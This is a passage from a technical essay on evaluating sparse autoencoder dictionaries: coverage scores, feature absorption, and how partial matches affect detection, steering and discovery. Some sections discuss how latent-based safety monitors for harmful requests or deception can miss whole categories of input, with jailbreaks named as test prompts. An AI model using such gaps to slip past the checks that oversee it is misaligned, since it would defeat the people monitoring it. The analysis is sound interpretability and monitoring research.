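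Klotz and colleagues tested FBMP on bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped breast, and on everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They used SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. FBMP consistently matched the labels better than the best single latent did, though all the SAEs scored well below a linear probe trained on the same activations.

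A Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents scored 0.34 on the everyday scenes with FBMP, which chooses latents that complement each other, but 0.08 when the researchers took the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores. Most groups stayed small even with a limit of 20 latents. In one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five latents, and very few needed more than ten. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

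A wider dictionary has more latents, so more will match a concept by chance, and a wider SAE can score higher without having learned more. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues apply the same matching method to an untrained SAE of the same size, with random weights, and subtract its score from the trained SAE's. The untrained scores rose steadily with width in all four combinations of dataset and image model.

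### Changing one attribute at a time

A group of latents can match an attribute's labels without responding to the attribute itself. Klotz and colleagues looked at the latent that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE. The four images that activated it most were all related to tennis, but not all showed a ball.

An image generator edited photographs to change only one thing in each, for example by giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. The checked set had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes.

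For each pair, the group for an added or removed attribute scores +1 if it starts firing after the edit, −1 if it stops and 0 if it does not change. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones, so it is highest when the groups for added attributes start firing and the groups for removed attributes stop. A perfect score is 2 for the birds, where each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

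Wider dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird images with CLIP, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes with CLIP, the response also declined in the widest TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The response of Matryoshka SAEs there kept improving up to 2,048 latents, although it was lower overall than for the other designs. With DINOv2, the declines were milder.

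Composed latents could explain some of this. Suppose a wide SAE has latents for several species with striped breasts but none for stripes. Together, those latents would match the label "striped breast" well in ordinary photographs. But if someone added stripes to a different species, those latents might not fire. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Groups for attributes that the edits should not have affected also changed state in about 12 percent of cases for the scenes and 21 percent for the birds. The edits or the latents are therefore somewhat noisy, and small differences in response may not mean much. Untrained SAEs still scored close to zero on this test, so it exposed accidental matches better than the matching score alone.

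The rules discussed so far lead to very different results for our dictionary:

| Rule | "Starts with S" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 above 0.5 | covered | not covered |
| F1 of the best latent | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of at least 0.60 | covered (0.92) | covered (0.67) |
| F1 of all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| F1 with recall per region | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| IoU of the main latent, or one blue latent, with a formula | 0.91, excluding ten words | 1.00, for "blue AND square" |
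| FBMP with up to 3 latents | 0.909 | 1.00 |
| FBMP with no limit | 0.960 | 1.00 |

### Why pooling needs a limit

Pooling gives fair credit to a dictionary that splits a concept into a few sensible parts, but without a limit it also gives full credit to a dictionary that doesn't represent the concept at all.

Suppose another SAE has no latent for "starts with S" but has a perfect latent for each of the 400 different words that make up the 1,000 S-tokens in our test text. If we pool all 400 latents, they detect every S-token without a false alarm. Their F1 is 1.0, higher than the 0.960 of the dictionary that has a main S latent.

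If the same SAE also had latents for all the other words, it would get a perfect score for any other property of words, such as "has an even number of letters" or "contains a double vowel". It would even get a perfect score for a set of words chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on this test therefore shows only that the SAE can distinguish words.

A limit on the number of latents prevents this. If the most common S-word accounts for 20 of the 1,000 tokens, three single-word latents can detect at most 60 tokens, for an F1 of 0.11. But no single limit is right for every concept. Three latents are enough for "blue" in our example but not for a colour that appears in ten shapes.

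We can also choose the latents using some words and test them on others. The main S latent should detect most of the new S-words, while latents for the old words will detect none of them, so the pooled F1 of the word-only dictionary drops from 1.0 to zero. Splitting the text at random would not reveal this drop, because most common words would appear in both halves.

"Blue" would fail a similar test, because a group of latents chosen using only squares and circles would not activate on blue triangles. Like the 400 word latents, the three composed latents are a collection of special cases, but there are few enough of them to list.

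Pooling decoder directions can be misleading too. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) took concept directions from a network trained with human labels and tried to rebuild each one as a sum of SAE decoder directions, using only positive weights and penalizing large ones. Their coverage score is the share of the concept directions' squared length that these sums recover.

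Rocchi and colleagues found that a random, untrained SAE scored higher than a trained one in all six of their comparisons. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the random SAE scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.01. They think the random score is high because the decoder directions have no learned structure. Random directions point every way, so some mixture will come close to almost any target.

The trained SAE did better on other measures, which used all of an SAE's latents to predict how strongly each labelled concept was present in an image. On ImageNet, the predictions explained 77 percent of the variance for the trained SAE and 27 percent for the random one. On bird photographs the gap was smaller, at 86 and 77 percent, so even a good prediction from all the latents at once can be weak evidence that training has found the concepts. Rocchi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together.

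### What to report for each concept

An evaluation could report the score of the best single latent, the score of the union, the number of latents in the union and the cases that remain undetected. Readers can then see how a dictionary covers a concept and apply their own scoring rule. Which result matters most depends on how someone wants to use the dictionary.

| Concept | Best latent: precision, recall, F1 | F1 of the union | Latents in the union | Remaining misses |
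|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 0.94, 0.85, 0.895 | 0.960 | 11 | 30 of 1,000 |
| "Blue" | 1.00, 0.33, 0.50 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 of 900 |
| "Starts with S" in the word-only dictionary | 1.00, 0.02, 0.04 | 1.00 | 400 | 0 of 1,000 |

The union score alone would rank the word-only dictionary above the one with a main S latent. Reporting the number of latents and the best single-latent score alongside it makes this problem obvious. Reporting F1 after one, three and ten latents would also show how quickly the score rises as latents are added. The same figures for an untrained SAE of equal width would show how much of the score is due to chance.

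A short list of the missed cases can be more informative than their number. If most of the main S latent's 150 misses are on a few words, each with its own latent, absorption is a likely cause. If the misses are spread across many rare words, the latent may respond too weakly. For the 30 S-words that no latent in the union detects, a linear probe can help show whether the gap is in the SAE or in the model.

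## What a partial match is worth in detection, intervention and discovery

Different scoring rules give different scores to a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short". The consequences of relying on that latent are easier to work out, and they depend on whether someone wants to detect a known concept, change it inside the model, or find out which concepts matter.

### How 95 percent recall can hide a complete gap

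Consider a company that uses a single latent to flag harmful requests to a chatbot. In testing, the latent has a recall of 95 percent. That figure is an average over different kinds of request, weighted by how common they are:

$$R = \sum_s w_s\, r_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of harmful requests of kind $s$, and $r_s$ is the latent's recall on that kind. Suppose 5 percent of harmful requests ask for help with poisoning someone, and a "poisoning" latent has absorbed the general concept of harm. The main latent can then catch every other request but none of the poisoning requests, which gives an overall recall of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

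At worst, all the misses fall on one kind, so the overall figure guarantees only that

$$r_s \geq 1 - \frac{1-R}{w_s}$$

| Share of all positive cases | Lowest possible recall on that kind if overall recall is 95% |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

Random misses would do less damage than absorption. If the latent independently missed each request with a probability of 5 percent, someone who sent ten requests about poisoning would have about a one in ten trillion chance of avoiding detection every time. Under absorption, the latent misses all ten requests, and its recall also depends on the mix of requests. If poisoning grew from 5 to 50 percent of harmful requests, recall would fall from 95 to 50 percent, even though neither the model nor the SAE had changed.

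A test set may not reveal the problem. If a kind of request makes up 1 percent of the positive cases, a random sample of 100 of those cases has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Even a large sample helps only if someone sorts the misses by kind. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes latents risky for high-stakes classification, where a latent would need to fully track concepts such as bias or deceptive behaviour.

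Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a gap in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

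They did not check whether another latent carried the same concept in French, so this may not be absorption. The latent may represent an English phrase, in which case "living room" is too broad a label. Either way, a detector using this latent would miss the French cases.

Latents can also stop firing when concepts occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that, in artificial data with 10 features, some latents that fired for one feature alone did not fire when a second feature was present. Few unexpected latents fired in their place, so composition is an unlikely explanation, and the paper suggests hedging as the cause. A detector that works when a concept occurs alone may therefore fail when it occurs with others.

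### Latents and probes as detectors

Anyone with enough labelled examples to test a latent could also train a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained k-sparse SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents and applied five standard methods directly to the model's activations.

Because people can try several methods and keep the best, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels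 were wrong.

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). A linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

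The same pattern appears outside language models. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examines Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. For strands, a common structural element, a probe had an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. For helices, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73.

These results don't establish that absorption is the cause. Kantamneni and colleagues first tested whether their SAE probes relied on accidental patterns in the training data. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the original drop. They concluded that accidental patterns were not the main problem, and pointed to latents that did not generalise, such as the one for "living room".

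Smith and colleagues list absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but do not test whether it explains their results. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all, or that it may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Absorption is one way an SAE can learn a concept badly. They guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

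If absorption were the main cause, SAEs with less of it should make better detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. But their probes used 16 latents at a time, so they could include some absorbing latents. Karvonen and colleagues used a single latent and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual values of L0, although all the designs scored similarly.

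Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, questioned in a comment on the DeepMind report whether such experiments test the dictionary at all. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than one on the full activations. Another commenter noted that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then have an advantage over a latent that matched the model's concept exactly.

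We can rule out a mismatch in definitions by using artificial data, where the labels are the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes for the 4,096 most common features in their data and got an average F1 of 0.974. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, so at least some of the gap comes from the SAEs. The data contained hierarchies, which encourage absorption, but it also contained correlated and overlapping features, so we cannot say how much of the gap absorption explains.

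A union of latents could cover the missing cases, but choosing the right latents usually requires labelled examples of those cases. Someone with these examples could train a probe on them instead. A high union score is therefore less useful for detecting a known concept than it looks, unless the user also needs to see which latents led to each decision.

### Editing the first letter of a word

A detector only reads activations. In an intervention, researchers change them and check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. Chanin and colleagues used first-letter latents to try to make Gemma-2-2B give the wrong first letter for a word:

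1. Choose the latent that best matches the probe for the word's real first letter, and another for a randomly chosen new letter.
2. Run the word through the model and encode its activation with the SAE.
3. Set the latent for the real letter to zero.
4. Set the latent for the new letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter.
5. Measure how much the probability of the real letter falls and that of the new letter rises.

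The edits worked best in layers 7 to 9 and with SAEs that had an L0 of about 75 to 150. SAEs with about 16,000 latents did better than those with 65,000. In the best cases, a substantial share of the probability moved to the new letter. The averages don't show that the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Success also depended on the pair of letters.

Absorption would produce this pattern. On "short", the "starts with S" latent is already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing. In the earlier example, the "short" latent still adds about 0.6 units of the S direction. If the edit adds 0.6 units of T, the model receives equal amounts of S and T instead of T alone.

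Chanin and colleagues did not report whether the words that resisted editing were the ones with absorbing latents. Some information about the letter could also remain in the SAE's reconstruction error. They link the success of the edits to the latents' higher F1 scores, but F1 in the first 13 layers was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50, below the best range for editing. Absorption decreases as L0 rises, which could explain why editing worked best at a higher L0 than classification did.

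Absorption should interfere more with removing a concept than with adding it. Activating the parent's latent still adds only the parent's direction, as in the toy model, but removing the parent requires turning off every latent that supplies it. Composition makes both adding and removing harder. If the dictionary has only "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", using one of them to add blue also adds a shape, and removing blue from a blue square also removes the square.

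Good steering requires more than the right decoder direction. In the Boltz-1 experiments, steering with a probe's direction changed how much coil, or irregular structure, the model predicted in a protein, but steering with the best coil latent did not.

### Removing a concept with a limited number of latents

Karvonen and colleagues include two tests in SAEBench that set a fixed number of latents to zero and measure how much of a concept remains. They consider this stricter than amplifying a few latents, which may change a model's behaviour even if many other latents represent the same concept. They tried 5 to 500 latents and focused on 20, which they thought was a practical number for a person to inspect.

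The first test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, the training biographies are all of male professors or female nurses, so the classifier learns to use both profession and gender. The researchers find the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

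$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{abl}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession.

Suppose these accuracies are 0.70 before the change and 0.95 for the classifier trained on profession. If setting 20 latents to zero raises accuracy to 0.90, the score is 0.8. But if latents for names such as "Lily" have absorbed part of the gender concept and are not among the 20, the classifier can still use gender in biographies with those names. Accuracy might then rise only to 0.80, for a score of 0.4. Leaving a composed latent for "female nurse" active preserves some of the bias, but switching it off also removes information about the profession.

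The second test, targeted probe perturbation, uses several classes, such as dentist, accountant and architect. The researchers train a probe for each class, switch off the latents most relevant to one class, and measure the loss of accuracy in every probe. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy without the latents chosen for class $i$, the score is

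$$S_{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative. If switching off the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.30 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02, dentist contributes 0.28 to the score. If much of the concept remains in latents outside the selected set, the dentist probe's accuracy might fall by only 0.10, and the contribution would drop to 0.08.

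Neither test distinguishes absorption from ordinary splitting. If a concept is split sensibly across 40 latents, switching off 20 will leave much of it intact, even if none of them has absorbed anything. On spurious correlation removal, most designs did worse as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting or absorption may be responsible. Chanin audited both tests and found them less reliable than the best version of k-sparse probing.

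Spurious correlation removal may also understate the harm absorption does in practice. It automates SHIFT, a method Marks helped to develop, in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. Marks values the method because it can remove an unwanted concept without labelled data isolating it. But someone looking for gender latents would probably keep one described as "Lily", even if it also encodes gender. SAEBench chooses latents with a labelled gender probe, so it can find this one whatever its description.

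### Finding concepts that nobody listed

A coverage list contains only concepts that someone thought of in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified beforehand. They say this explains why SAEs often do worse than simple methods in detection and steering, where the concept is known, but have done well in more exploratory work.

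In one study of what makes people click on news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on representations of the text, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and used a language model to describe what those latents responded to. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful.

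A partial match can be good enough for this purpose. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines express surprise, and that these average 120 clicks while the rest average 100. A latent fires only on surprising headlines but misses some of them at random. We can compare the headlines on which it fires with all the others, and divide the difference by its standard error to measure the strength of the evidence:

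| Latent's recall | Difference in average clicks | Strength of evidence, compared with full recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0 | 100% |
| 95% | 19.9 | 97% |
| 50% | 18.9 | 69% |
| 33% | 18.6 | 56% |

Even with a recall of one third, the latent keeps more than half of the signal. Once it has led the researchers to consider surprise as a hypothesis, they can label all 1,000 headlines for surprise and repeat the analysis without the latent. Peng, Movva and colleagues likewise argue that a latent that misses some cases may still lead researchers to the right concept, and later checks can catch the error. In detection and steering, however, the missed cases are failures.

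Precision matters more here. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study of how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a "rabbit" latent became active before the model began the second, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent that responded to all animals would have been much weaker evidence that the model planned to use that particular word.

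Composed latents can lead to the wrong hypothesis. If a latent for "surprise in a health story" predicts clicks, the cause may be surprise, health or the combination. Labelling the two properties separately would help show which. Absorption can also mislead if the missed cases differ from the rest. If surprising headlines about politics have their own latent and attract few readers, the general latent will make surprise look more effective than it is. Labelling the full set would correct this.

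SAEs have also helped researchers find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks was unusually good at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. A latent could reveal this even if it missed many of the questions. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar problems, but showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

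A partial match is much less useful for ruling something out. If a deception latent activates, researchers may have a reason to investigate the model. When it doesn't activate, they can conclude that deception is absent only if they know the latent has high recall on the kinds of deception that matter. An exploratory audit therefore becomes a detection task when someone wants to use it to show that the model is free of a problem.

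Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may consider known concepts more important. Marks estimates that only about 35 percent of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and sees more value in overseeing known aspects of a model's reasoning for which nobody can collect clean labelled data. Without such data, researchers may have no probe to replace an unreliable latent, and the cases the latent misses are harder to find.

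### Whether absorption loses information

When the "short" latent supplies the S direction, the reconstruction still contains the first letter. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* therefore describes absorbed cases as "explained elsewhere" rather than as pure false negatives. The proof by Chanin and colleagues supports this, since the reconstruction in their example stays perfect however strong absorption becomes. By this argument, a dictionary deserves more credit for an absorbed concept than for one that no latent represents.

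Much information can remain in the latents as a group even when single latents perform badly, as the results from Boltz-1 show. A probe that used all the latents together recovered about 97 percent of the F1 of a probe on the original activations in the model's trunk, and about 82 percent in the diffusion part, which generates the structure.

SAEs lose some information, though not necessarily because of absorption. Smith and colleagues trained probes on SAE reconstructions as well as on the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new data. A reconstruction that seems complete in ordinary tests may therefore lack information that matters on unfamiliar data.

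Preserving information is a low standard for a dictionary, even where nothing is lost. The original activations contain all the information, but we do not say that they cover a list of concepts in the sense that matters here. Researchers train SAEs to make that information easier to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

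To find the first letter of "short" in the SAE, a user has to know that it is in latent 1085, whose description mentions only the word. This is a minor inconvenience for a single word, but an explanation of how the model spells would have to include a separate latent for every absorbed word. Chanin and colleagues warn that such explanations may need many more latents than researchers expect.

People can sometimes infer the missing concept from a more specific latent. If a "golden retriever" latent fires, we know the image contains a dog, whether or not the "dog" latent fires. This works when the specific latent has an accurate description and implies the general concept. Many absorbing latents do not meet the second condition. The "st" latent, for example, also fires on "RestController".
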